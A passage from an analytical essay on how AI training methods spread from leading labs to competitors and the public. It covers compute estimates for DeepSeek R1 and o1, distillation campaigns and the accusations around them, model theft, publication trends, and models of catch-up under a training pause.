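Ordinary progress explains only part of this. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes models becoming three times cheaper to train each year. Over 4.3 months, that is a factor of 3^(4.3/12), or about 1.5, which leaves a factor of almost 7 to explain.

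The yearly rate is very uncertain, however. In its later review of the evidence, Epoch AI gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* concerns the rate at which followers reach a level others have already reached, which is the relevant rate for DeepSeek. An estimate in the discussion under it, based on three levels of capability, is a factor of 16 to 26 a year.

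The dates are also debatable, since most of the computation went into the base models. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, which was out by May 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which came out about seven months later, in December.

| Yearly progress | Explained in 4.3 months | Still unexplained | Explained in 7 months | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5× | 6.7× | 1.9× | 5.3× |
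| 10× | 2.3× | 4.4× | 3.8× | 2.6× |
| 50× | 4.1× | 2.5× | 9.8× | 1.0× |

With growth of 10 times a year and a lag of seven months, the unexplained factor is 2.6, which could easily be error. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch assumes that GPT-4o was the base and that OpenAI spent comparatively little on post-training, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. If the true figure were 1.5 × 10^25, there would be no unexplained factor.

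The R1 figure is firmer, because DeepSeek published the sizes of the model and its training data. But Epoch AI's estimate for the reinforcement learning was far too high, because it had to guess how many answers R1-Zero generated. It borrowed the settings of *DeepSeekMath*, 1,024 questions a step with 64 answers each, which over 8,000 steps makes about 524 million answers and 6 × 10^23 operations. It warned that this might be too high by a factor of two. The real number was about 5.3 million answers, a hundredth as many. Assuming the same average answer length, the reinforcement learning took only about 6 × 10^21 operations. R1's total hardly changes, because most of it went into training the base model, and o1's apparent disadvantage grows slightly, from a factor of 10 to about 12.

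Real improvements probably explain much of what remains. DeepSeek-V3 activates only a small share of its parameters for each token and stores the context more compactly than earlier models. DeepSeek had publicly described the storage technique by mid-2024. Better data, including outputs of other models, may have saved additional computing power. R1 also wasn't quite as good as o1. On the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported scores for both models, o1 did better on six, and Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall because companies tend to publish flattering results.

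The comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek had better methods than OpenAI, because a follower can train more cheaply than the leader did last year and still be less efficient than the leader is today. After looking at the base models, Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, as a measure of how much one method can contribute. It fitted a curve of score against computation to OpenAI's ordinary models and found the point where the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests in science and mathematics, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of 10. Much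 of the gain came from letting the model think longer, which takes extra computation for every answer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no benefit.

So for a few months, knowing how to train a reasoning model raised scores on those tests about as much as having ten times the chips. A regression that leaves out reasoning models doesn't measure this gain.

### Few secrets, or many dull ones

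Buck and Anders think that AI companies have few valuable secret methods left. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the safety organisation Redwood Research, they estimate that a job inside a frontier company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They rank algorithms and architecture last among the things worth knowing, and name only a few past secrets that mattered. Two of these, both now public, are reinforcement learning for reasoning and the Chinchilla rule, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published it.

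Buck's 2.5-month estimate measures the lag in information that would help him make AI safer, not the lag in methods. The exact settings of a training run hardly matter for that purpose. He is also unusually well informed, because he hears industry rumours and talks to employees all the time. A team limited to published papers would be further behind. Buck and Anders cite open-weight models as evidence that few secrets remain, but admit that these models probably learned a lot from closed ones, which hides how far behind the open models' algorithms are.

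Past cases give their view some support. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and without a full description of the method. The team's system used about half the computation and scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build a reasoning model after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed except confirmation that the approach would work.

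The opposing view is that the valuable secrets are more mundane than new algorithms. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Buck and Anders think the mix of training data isn't very important to keep track of, but it could be the most important item on the list for someone trying to build the model.

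Some good data is public, though. nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about a six-hundredth of the original cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. The data is a carefully filtered public collection of educational web pages. The split is one person's rough guess, and filtered web pages can't replace thousands of working environments, but the example shows that a large data advantage can become public.

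Experimental judgement is harder to copy. If followers could easily pick up the leaders' methods, they should need fewer experiments and could spend a larger share of their research computation on final training runs. Epoch AI compared three companies and found a larger share at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, which is too little evidence to settle whether the methods are easy to pick up.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A paper can describe a new algorithm, and once competitors know that it works, they seem to need only months to copy it. Ten thousand graded tasks from paid experts are too much to fit in a paper, but they aren't really secret, since anyone with enough money could commission similar ones. These tasks are a third part of the gap, alongside chips and methods, and that part would remain even if a company published every algorithm it had.

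### The public recipe on frontier chips

If a public team had as many chips as OpenAI, the floor would rise a long way. The R1 recipe reached roughly o1's level with about a tenth of o1's estimated computation, and there is no obvious reason it would have stopped improving there. The regression slopes imply that ten times as much computation would lift a model from 50% to between 61% and 69%.

With equal chips, the team's remaining lag would depend on how much the unpublished methods are worth. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that frontier training computation grows about fourfold a year. If better methods multiply the effect of that computation by another 3 to 10 times a year, the combined gain is equivalent to 12 to 40 times more computation each year. If the unpublished methods are worth a certain multiple of computation, the lag is the time the frontier takes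 to grow by that multiple at the combined rate.

| Value of unpublished methods | Lag with equal chips |
|---|---|
| 2× (few secrets) | 2 to 3 months |
| 5× (many, with much overlap) | 5 to 8 months |
| 10× (many, with little overlap) | 7 to 11 months |

These values are assumptions, since outsiders can't measure the secrets directly. The lags are longer than the four to six months by which open-weight models trail with far fewer chips, but the developers of those models also have private know-how and probably distillation to draw on, and their lag leaves out the release delay. The team could narrow the difference by starting from the best open-weight model.

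If the team can use its chips for only one large run, it has to choose among published ideas that nobody has publicly tested at that size, and a bad choice could waste most of the computation. If it can also run large experiments, it can find out which ideas work at that size, and some of the closed companies' advantage in judgement would disappear within a few runs. The jump would be largest in mathematics and competition programming, and smaller for long tasks with tools, because chips don't replace the missing environments.

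## How closed methods reach the public

A company's unpublished methods are worth less once other people know them. The company may publish them itself, or a competitor can work them out, hire somebody who knows them, train on the outputs of the company's model or steal its files. What gets out may be a general idea, detailed instructions or a working capability, and often it reaches only one competitor.

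### What companies publish themselves

OpenAI described GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model, in May 2020. The paper gave the design and the main training settings, but OpenAI kept the code, the dataset and the weights private. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, began writing its own training code that December and released a 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. Meta followed in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which was as large as GPT-3. Outside researchers therefore waited about two years for the weights of a model that size.

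Rough estimates from 2022 suggest that knowing GPT-3's settings saved a follower about 8% of the computing cost (90% confidence interval 1 to 20%). They also suggest that OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced. Not having a ready dataset delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks. If those delays add up, full disclosure would have shortened EleutherAI's 14-month project by about three months. EleutherAI published its own dataset, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

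A company that lets its researchers publish can hire better ones, because researchers want others to be able to check and admire their work. Nvidia released the training code for its Megatron language model but not the weights, which makes sense for a company that sells chips to people who train models. But these reasons to publish weaken as a method becomes more valuable to competitors. A company can also satisfy its researchers with a paper that leaves out the settings that matter most, as DeepSeek's first paper on R1 did.

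### Proof that something works

A demonstration conveys very little information, but it does so instantly and irreversibly. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ideas for improving a model, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order will take 5.5 months on average. An announcement that names the right idea cuts this to one month, while one that shows only the result leaves the same ten ideas to test, though the laboratory now knows that the search is worth finishing.

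When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed the general idea behind the model, which was reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. In its mathematics manuscripts of October 2026, OpenAI mostly disclosed results, such as a theorem about differential equations, which don't reveal how it trained the model that proved them.

A laboratory that knows the right idea also needs the other resources to make it work, such as a large enough base model.

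### Working backwards from a product

Customers can measure a closed model without inspecting it. For example, Epoch AI infers from response speeds that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. OpenAI charged for o1's hidden reasoning by the token, so customers could tell how long the reasoning was even though they couldn't read it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead, then others identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

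A team can come close to reproducing a closed method from an outline, as academics did with AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind demonstrated the system in late 2020, and the academics published their version, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure directly from a set of related protein sequences. They also knew that it used attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input against each other, and that one component handled rotations of the molecule consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measures used in training or the training tricks.

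The academic team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, an amount of computing a university can afford. RoseTTAFold's average accuracy was still about twice as far from a perfect score as AlphaFold 2's. Google DeepMind published its full paper on the same day as the academics, so nobody had to guess at the missing parts of AlphaFold 2's method any longer.

Reconstruction is slower for language models because the final training run is so much larger. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood every new method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept advancing. The leader can also copy its followers, especially those that publish. Reconstruction therefore helps followers stay competitive but does little to offset a large difference in computing power.

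### People who change jobs

Employees know things that their company never writes down, such as which datasets worked poorly and which promising results didn't hold up in a larger run. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, although taking confidential documents is still illegal.

A new hire can explain a method within days, but their knowledge of the latest work soon becomes dated. Buck and Anders estimate that a job inside a frontier company gives about 2.5 months of foresight, which suggests how quickly this happens, although their estimate concerns information useful for safety work. A competitor that relies on hiring therefore needs to keep recruiting people who have recently left frontier companies. Their judgement about how to run experiments probably stays useful for longer.

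Hiring also doesn't clearly favour the followers. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French developer with much less computing power, but others have gone the opposite way. Epoch AI puts early-career pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower prices in China, it still finds that the American companies pay about twice as much. It guesses that pay is part of why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

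### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a large number of prompts, and a developer trains another model (the student) to make those answers more likely. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's training reduces

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it.

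Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour but not the method behind it, because the only thing in this formula that comes from the teacher is its text. The reward rules, training problems and failed experiments behind that text are missing. A developer with R1's answers can train a good student without learning that DeepSeek set ε to 10 or that tree search had failed.

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 10%, a student trained on those numbers learns all three from one example. Customers of closed models usually get only the word the model outputs, so their students need many more examples to learn the same thing.

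Text alone can still be enough. DeepSeek fine-tuned several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples. (Epoch AI writes that these students also had R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text.)

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
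| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Testing it only on MATH would greatly overstate how much of R1's overall ability it kept.

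The most informative student is the 32-billion-parameter one, which scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Using reinforcement learning on a model of the same type and size, DeepSeek got 47% and Yu and colleagues got 50%. At that size, then, access to a strong teacher helped more than the best published recipe of early 2025.

It also took little data. At around 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data.

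Distillation saves less computation when a model has to be good at a broad range of skills. Epoch AI thinks the scattered evidence weakly supports a several-fold saving in that case, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not close it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts.

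### Why the teacher has to keep improving

The loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so more examples bring the student closer to the teacher but don't train it to surpass the teacher. Further improvement requires a better teacher or a different source of feedback, such as a program that checks answers. If access ends, the developer keeps the student and the stored answers, but both still reflect the last teacher the developer could use.

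Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that MiniMax was collecting answers from an older Claude model when Anthropic released a new one, and that within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

A strong model can do more than supply answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against written criteria. It also says distillers use closed models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for such training. The published recipes for agents lack both graders and tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to advance its research on model architecture and reinforcement learning environments. This could help Alibaba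 develop its own methods, though none of it would reveal how Anthropic trained Claude.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which focused on programming agents and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, whose targets also included data analysis and computer vision. It attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, many of them aimed at reasoning.

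By September the numbers were much larger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic was now accusing seven Chinese laboratories. The totals below are Anthropic's, as Infobae reports them. The daily averages assume each period covers whole months.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
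|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

Part of the increase may come from better detection. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. The September figure is five times as large, though the two periods mostly overlap.

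It is also unclear how much of the traffic became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and trained on the replies. But the customers received those replies too, so the companies may have done this partly to sell a better service than their own models could provide.

The volume would in any case be more than enough for distillation. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, 10 million of them would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the same average length, Alibaba's would contain about 1.5 trillion. The real exchanges may have been much shorter, since *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) puts the combined total for six Chinese developers at only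 "billions of tokens".

OpenAI describes a smaller campaign with a more valuable target, its models' full reasoning. Closed developers hide this reasoning because a student model learns much more from it than from a final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators tried to make the company's models reproduce the hidden text. They did not break its encryption or enter a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly over two days in July, and says OpenAI places people associated with Moonshot at the core of the effort.

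OpenAI was not sure that all the operators belonged together and did not say how many requests succeeded. Even if every request had yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would have been 80 million, a fiftieth of the R1 set.

### What the accused reply

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who ridiculed the idea that the company had copied Claude Fable 5. By Xian's dates, Moonshot would have had two weeks to train a frontier model, because Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July.

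The timing is good evidence against Fable 5 having shaped most of Kimi K3's training, but weaker evidence against its use in late fine-tuning, which needs comparatively little data. The dates are uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues' figures imply that Fable 5 was released in early June, which would make the interval about five weeks. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, which had been available for months.

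The claim about Fable 5 seems less well supported than the rest of the case. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the American agencies accuse Moonshot of extracting significant data from that model. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving any Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case may be Z.ai's. According to Infobae, Z.ai targeted Fable's hacking skills, found its defences too strong and switched to Opus 4.6. If that case is Z.ai's, the report contains no case of Moonshot extracting data from Fable 5, though the agencies may have other evidence.

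China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a ministry spokesperson who describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the ministry also accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models". Several of the experts Shen cites argue that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and that American companies have therefore lobbied instead of suing.

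These replies concern whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened, and there is decent evidence that it did. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses and request data, in some cases to particular researchers, and says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Just Security finds the same pattern in OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee, which describes code that DeepSeek employees wrote to reach American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into industry.

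The evidence on how much distillation helped is much weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". Both the agencies and Anthropic have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. The best test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, but no one has published such a comparison.

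The agencies' claim that DeepSeek used copied data matters less for R1 than it seems, because the published reinforcement learning method works even if DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 partly on another company's outputs. Other teams have since got similar improvements by training on checked answers. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought it.

### How closed developers can cut off distillation

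Banning accounts has worked poorly. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and Just Security writes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Better protection of hidden reasoning has been more effective. Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not repeat their attacks after the companies responded.

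The surest defence against distillation is to keep the best model inside the company or sell it only to selected customers. The company would lose revenue, but rivals would have to distil from an older model because they couldn't query the best one. The release delay therefore also limits how much rivals can gain from distillation.

### Stolen files

Delaney and Acharya argue that a country trying to reach the frontier by theft would have to steal internal models as soon as they exist, because public models are already months old.

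What a thief gains depends on which files are stolen. Weights provide the model's full ability immediately. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is 671 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But the thief still needs chips to run the model and skill to improve it. Code and internal documents are less useful at first, but they can show how to build the next model.

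Known incidents have been more limited. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such access lets an outsider use the models, and perhaps distil them, until someone notices, but it doesn't include the weights. A successful theft by a competent state might never become known.

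The research organisation RAND ranks the security of AI developers on five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the world's most capable attackers. Google has said that Gemini 2.5 is in line with the second level. Delaney and Acharya think reaching the fifth would be too expensive for any single company and would slow its research.

### The largest companies publish less

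Publication is the only one of these routes that gives everyone a complete method, and the largest companies have become more careful about it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI work. The method lag for a paper under that embargo is at least six months, even if the researchers write it up the day they finish.

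The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Their average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which used different criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers subjects unrelated to training, such as how people use the models.

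Meta made the most visible change. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Less than two years later the company withheld the weights of Muse Spark, and it now releases only smaller models openly. Since mid-2024 Alibaba has similarly opened most of its models but kept the best ones closed. Baidu moved the other way after DeepSeek released R1. It opened its ERNIE 4.5 model and named DeepSeek as a reason. Epoch AI isn't sure that Baidu has kept to the new policy.

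Whether a company releases its models' weights is a poor guide to whether it publishes its methods. Researchers at Meta helped produce the ScaleRL study in October 2025, half a year before the company kept the weights of its best model private. DeepSeek continues to release weights, but its recent models met fewer of Ul Islam and Zaman's disclosure criteria than its earlier ones.

The fullest published training recipes now come from organisations that don't have the best models, such as the developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which develop leading open-weight models, still describe parts of their training. If even a few such organisations changed their publication policies, the supply of new public methods could shrink quickly.

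### Rivals and the public record

A secret can spread through the whole industry without reaching the public. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic and explains a training method there, both companies know it, but university researchers still can't look it up.

| Route | What a rival can gain | What enters the published record |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The same as everyone else | The paper, code, data or weights |
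| Proof that something works | A direction for its research | The fact that it works |
| Reconstruction | A working method, often a rougher one | Nothing, unless the rival publishes it |
| Hiring | Recipes, failed experiments and judgement | Nothing, unless the new employer publishes them |
| Distillation | Part of the teacher's behaviour | Nothing, unless someone releases the student's weights |
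| Theft | Weights, code or documents | Nothing, unless the thief posts them |

A method becomes more likely to reach the public as more companies learn it. Suppose each company that knows it has a 10% chance of publishing it in a given year, independently of the others. If five companies know it, the chance that at least one publishes that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but a single willing publisher is enough. DeepSeek, for example, published how to train a reasoning model, while OpenAI, which had announced the idea, kept its recipe secret.

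Distillation can make publicly available models more capable without making any new methods public. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, then releasing Kimi K3's weights made some of Claude's ability public. Anyone with enough chips can now run Kimi K3 or use it to train other models, but they still don't know how Anthropic produced that ability.

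## If training stops but research continues

A ban on the largest training runs would hold back the biggest closed models, but most published research on training methods uses far less computing power than those runs. Universities and smaller companies could therefore keep improving published methods. How fast they improve them would depend on how much research fits under the limit and how much they normally borrow from the leading labs.

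### What researchers have done with small budgets

The estimate that half of recent innovations needed only a few chips comes from Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, then used the original papers to add up the computation behind each one's experiments and note the hardware. About half took no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half. The transformer took one machine with eight much older chips.

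Nine of the 36 used almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can check that the result is as good without training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading the memory that training requires across a cluster, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A limit of eight chips would have blocked it, even though a limit on total computation would not have.

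The 2024 innovations look very different from the older ones. All eight that Barnett dates to that year took more computation than GPT-2, which took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, and seven took at least thirty times as much. He has no hardware figure for any of the eight, so the estimate for eight H100s rests on work from 2023 and earlier. The compute-heavy group includes DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and compact storage of context. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1-405B for similar or better performance. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out the experiments behind some of the most valuable public methods of 2024.

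But a pause on frontier training could set its limit much higher. The most compute-intensive innovation on Barnett's list took 3.9 × 10^23 operations across all its experiments, about an eighth of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. A cap of 10^24 operations would have blocked none of the 36 innovations.

A fixed compute cap would become more restrictive over time. The computation used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost none. Computing power per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress.

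Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often doesn't test whether it works in a large model, so the true figures are higher. But these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller tests, stop bad ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small models. Barnett also had to leave out discoveries that closed companies didn't publish.

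He didn't study post-training either, so reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a separate check. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10^21 operations, only about three times GPT-2's total, but DeepSeek ran it on 512 chips for 198 hours. On eight of the same chips, it would have taken 17 months. The ScaleRL experiments used 400,000 GPU-hours, which would take more than five and a half years on eight chips. An eight-chip limit would have made both impractical, although both used far less compute than a frontier pre-training run.

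Barnett cites a threefold yearly saving in training computation. If that continued under a cap, a permitted run after two years could match what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. If the cap halved progress on a logarithmic scale, the factor would be three instead of nine. The cap could slow progress by more than half, because the methods that need large experiments may also be the ones that help most, but permitted runs would still produce more capable models over time.

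### A follower that borrows most of its progress

The threefold rate comes from years in which the leaders were also advancing, and outsiders learned a lot from them. A leader that stops has a fixed stock of things to teach. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries, one ahead of the other in AI. The follower's progress each month is

own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

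The second term, diffusion, covers everything the follower learns from the leader by any route. The capability index is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.0585, six months behind.

When the leader halts, diffusion adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062 a month, and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan's follower takes 12 months to catch up. It would take less than eight at the initial combined speed, but diffusion slows as the gap narrows. The table below gives the equation's solution month by month. Its last column shows a follower that does no research of its own.

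| Months since the halt | Gap remaining | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research | Gap remaining with diffusion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0062 | 0.0014 | 100% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.0041 | 0.0018 | 73% |
| 6 | 39% | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 53% |
| 9 | 18% | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 38% |
| 12 | 0% | 0 | 0.0032 | 28% |

By month six the two sources contribute about equally, and by the end the follower's own research is doing all the work. Without it, the follower closes about a tenth of whatever gap is left each month:

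gap remaining = original gap × e^(−0.106 × months)

The gap shrinks to 28% of its initial size after 12 months and 8% after 24, but a follower that only copies a halted leader never closes it completely.

### Why more chips shorten the wait

Own research more than doubles over the year in the table, mostly because Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing. It doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. The follower's improving models add a little more. If its own research stayed at 0.0014 a month, the gap would take almost 16 months to close:

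ln(1 + 0.0062 / 0.0014) / 0.106 ≈ 16

Gan also considers a pause in which both countries stop advancing but keep installing chips, and the follower secretly breaks the agreement. The follower catches up in 12 months if it breaks the agreement at the outset, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The capability gap is the same size in each case, but the follower has more computing power for research the longer it waits.

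A training cap that doesn't limit chip purchases would have a similar effect on public research. No team could train a model above the cap, but each could run more experiments below it every year. Since the computation behind a typical public innovation has been growing 2.5-fold a year, teams might need that extra capacity just to maintain the current pace of innovation.

### Applying the model to public research

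These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured them. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, then chose rates of research and diffusion that fit. The 81% follows from those two inputs and is sensitive to them. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up implies that the follower borrows 94% of its progress if it starts four months behind, but only 58% if it starts eight months behind.

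Applying the model to the published record is also an analogy, because Gan's follower is a country. A country gains from every route of diffusion, while the public gains from most of them only if somebody publishes, so the public's diffusion rate is probably lower than 0.106. In Gan's full model, halving the rate lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to only 14.9, because the follower's own research has time to grow.

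Diffusion may also slow more near the end than the equation predicts, because training environments and experimental judgement are likely to spread last, and there is no obvious reason a tenth of what remains should leak every month. Distillation closes only the gap to the released frontier.

Public AI research would stop advancing only if public researchers made no progress of their own and learned nothing more from the leading labs. Neither is likely if the pause covers only large training runs.

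### When followers publish and when leaders keep working

If the leading companies stop but their followers carry on and publish their work, publicly available AI would catch up with the best closed model and eventually pass it. Open-weight developers would drive much of this progress, since they already trail by only four to six months on broad measures and have their own chips. If the followers caught up but kept their methods and weights private, the leading companies would lose their advantage, but publicly available AI would hardly improve.

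A leader that slows down without stopping can keep part of its lead indefinitely. If its speed and the follower's own research are both constant, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own research) / diffusion rate

In Gan's model, the leader initially advances 0.0123 a month at full speed. If it slowed to 0.003, about a quarter of that, and the follower's own research stayed at 0.0014, the gap would settle at 0.015, about a quarter of its original size. To keep the whole gap, the leader would have to move at about 62% of full speed. If it used secrecy to cut diffusion to a quarter of the usual rate, it could keep the whole gap at a quarter of full speed.

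Under a training cap, a company can still move chips and staff from its next giant run to small experiments, better data and new training environments. It can also keep improving the models it already has. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a five-hundredth of the computation used to pre-train its base model, so a company could stay within a cap on the size of single runs and still try hundreds of variations, using no more computation than one such pre-training run.

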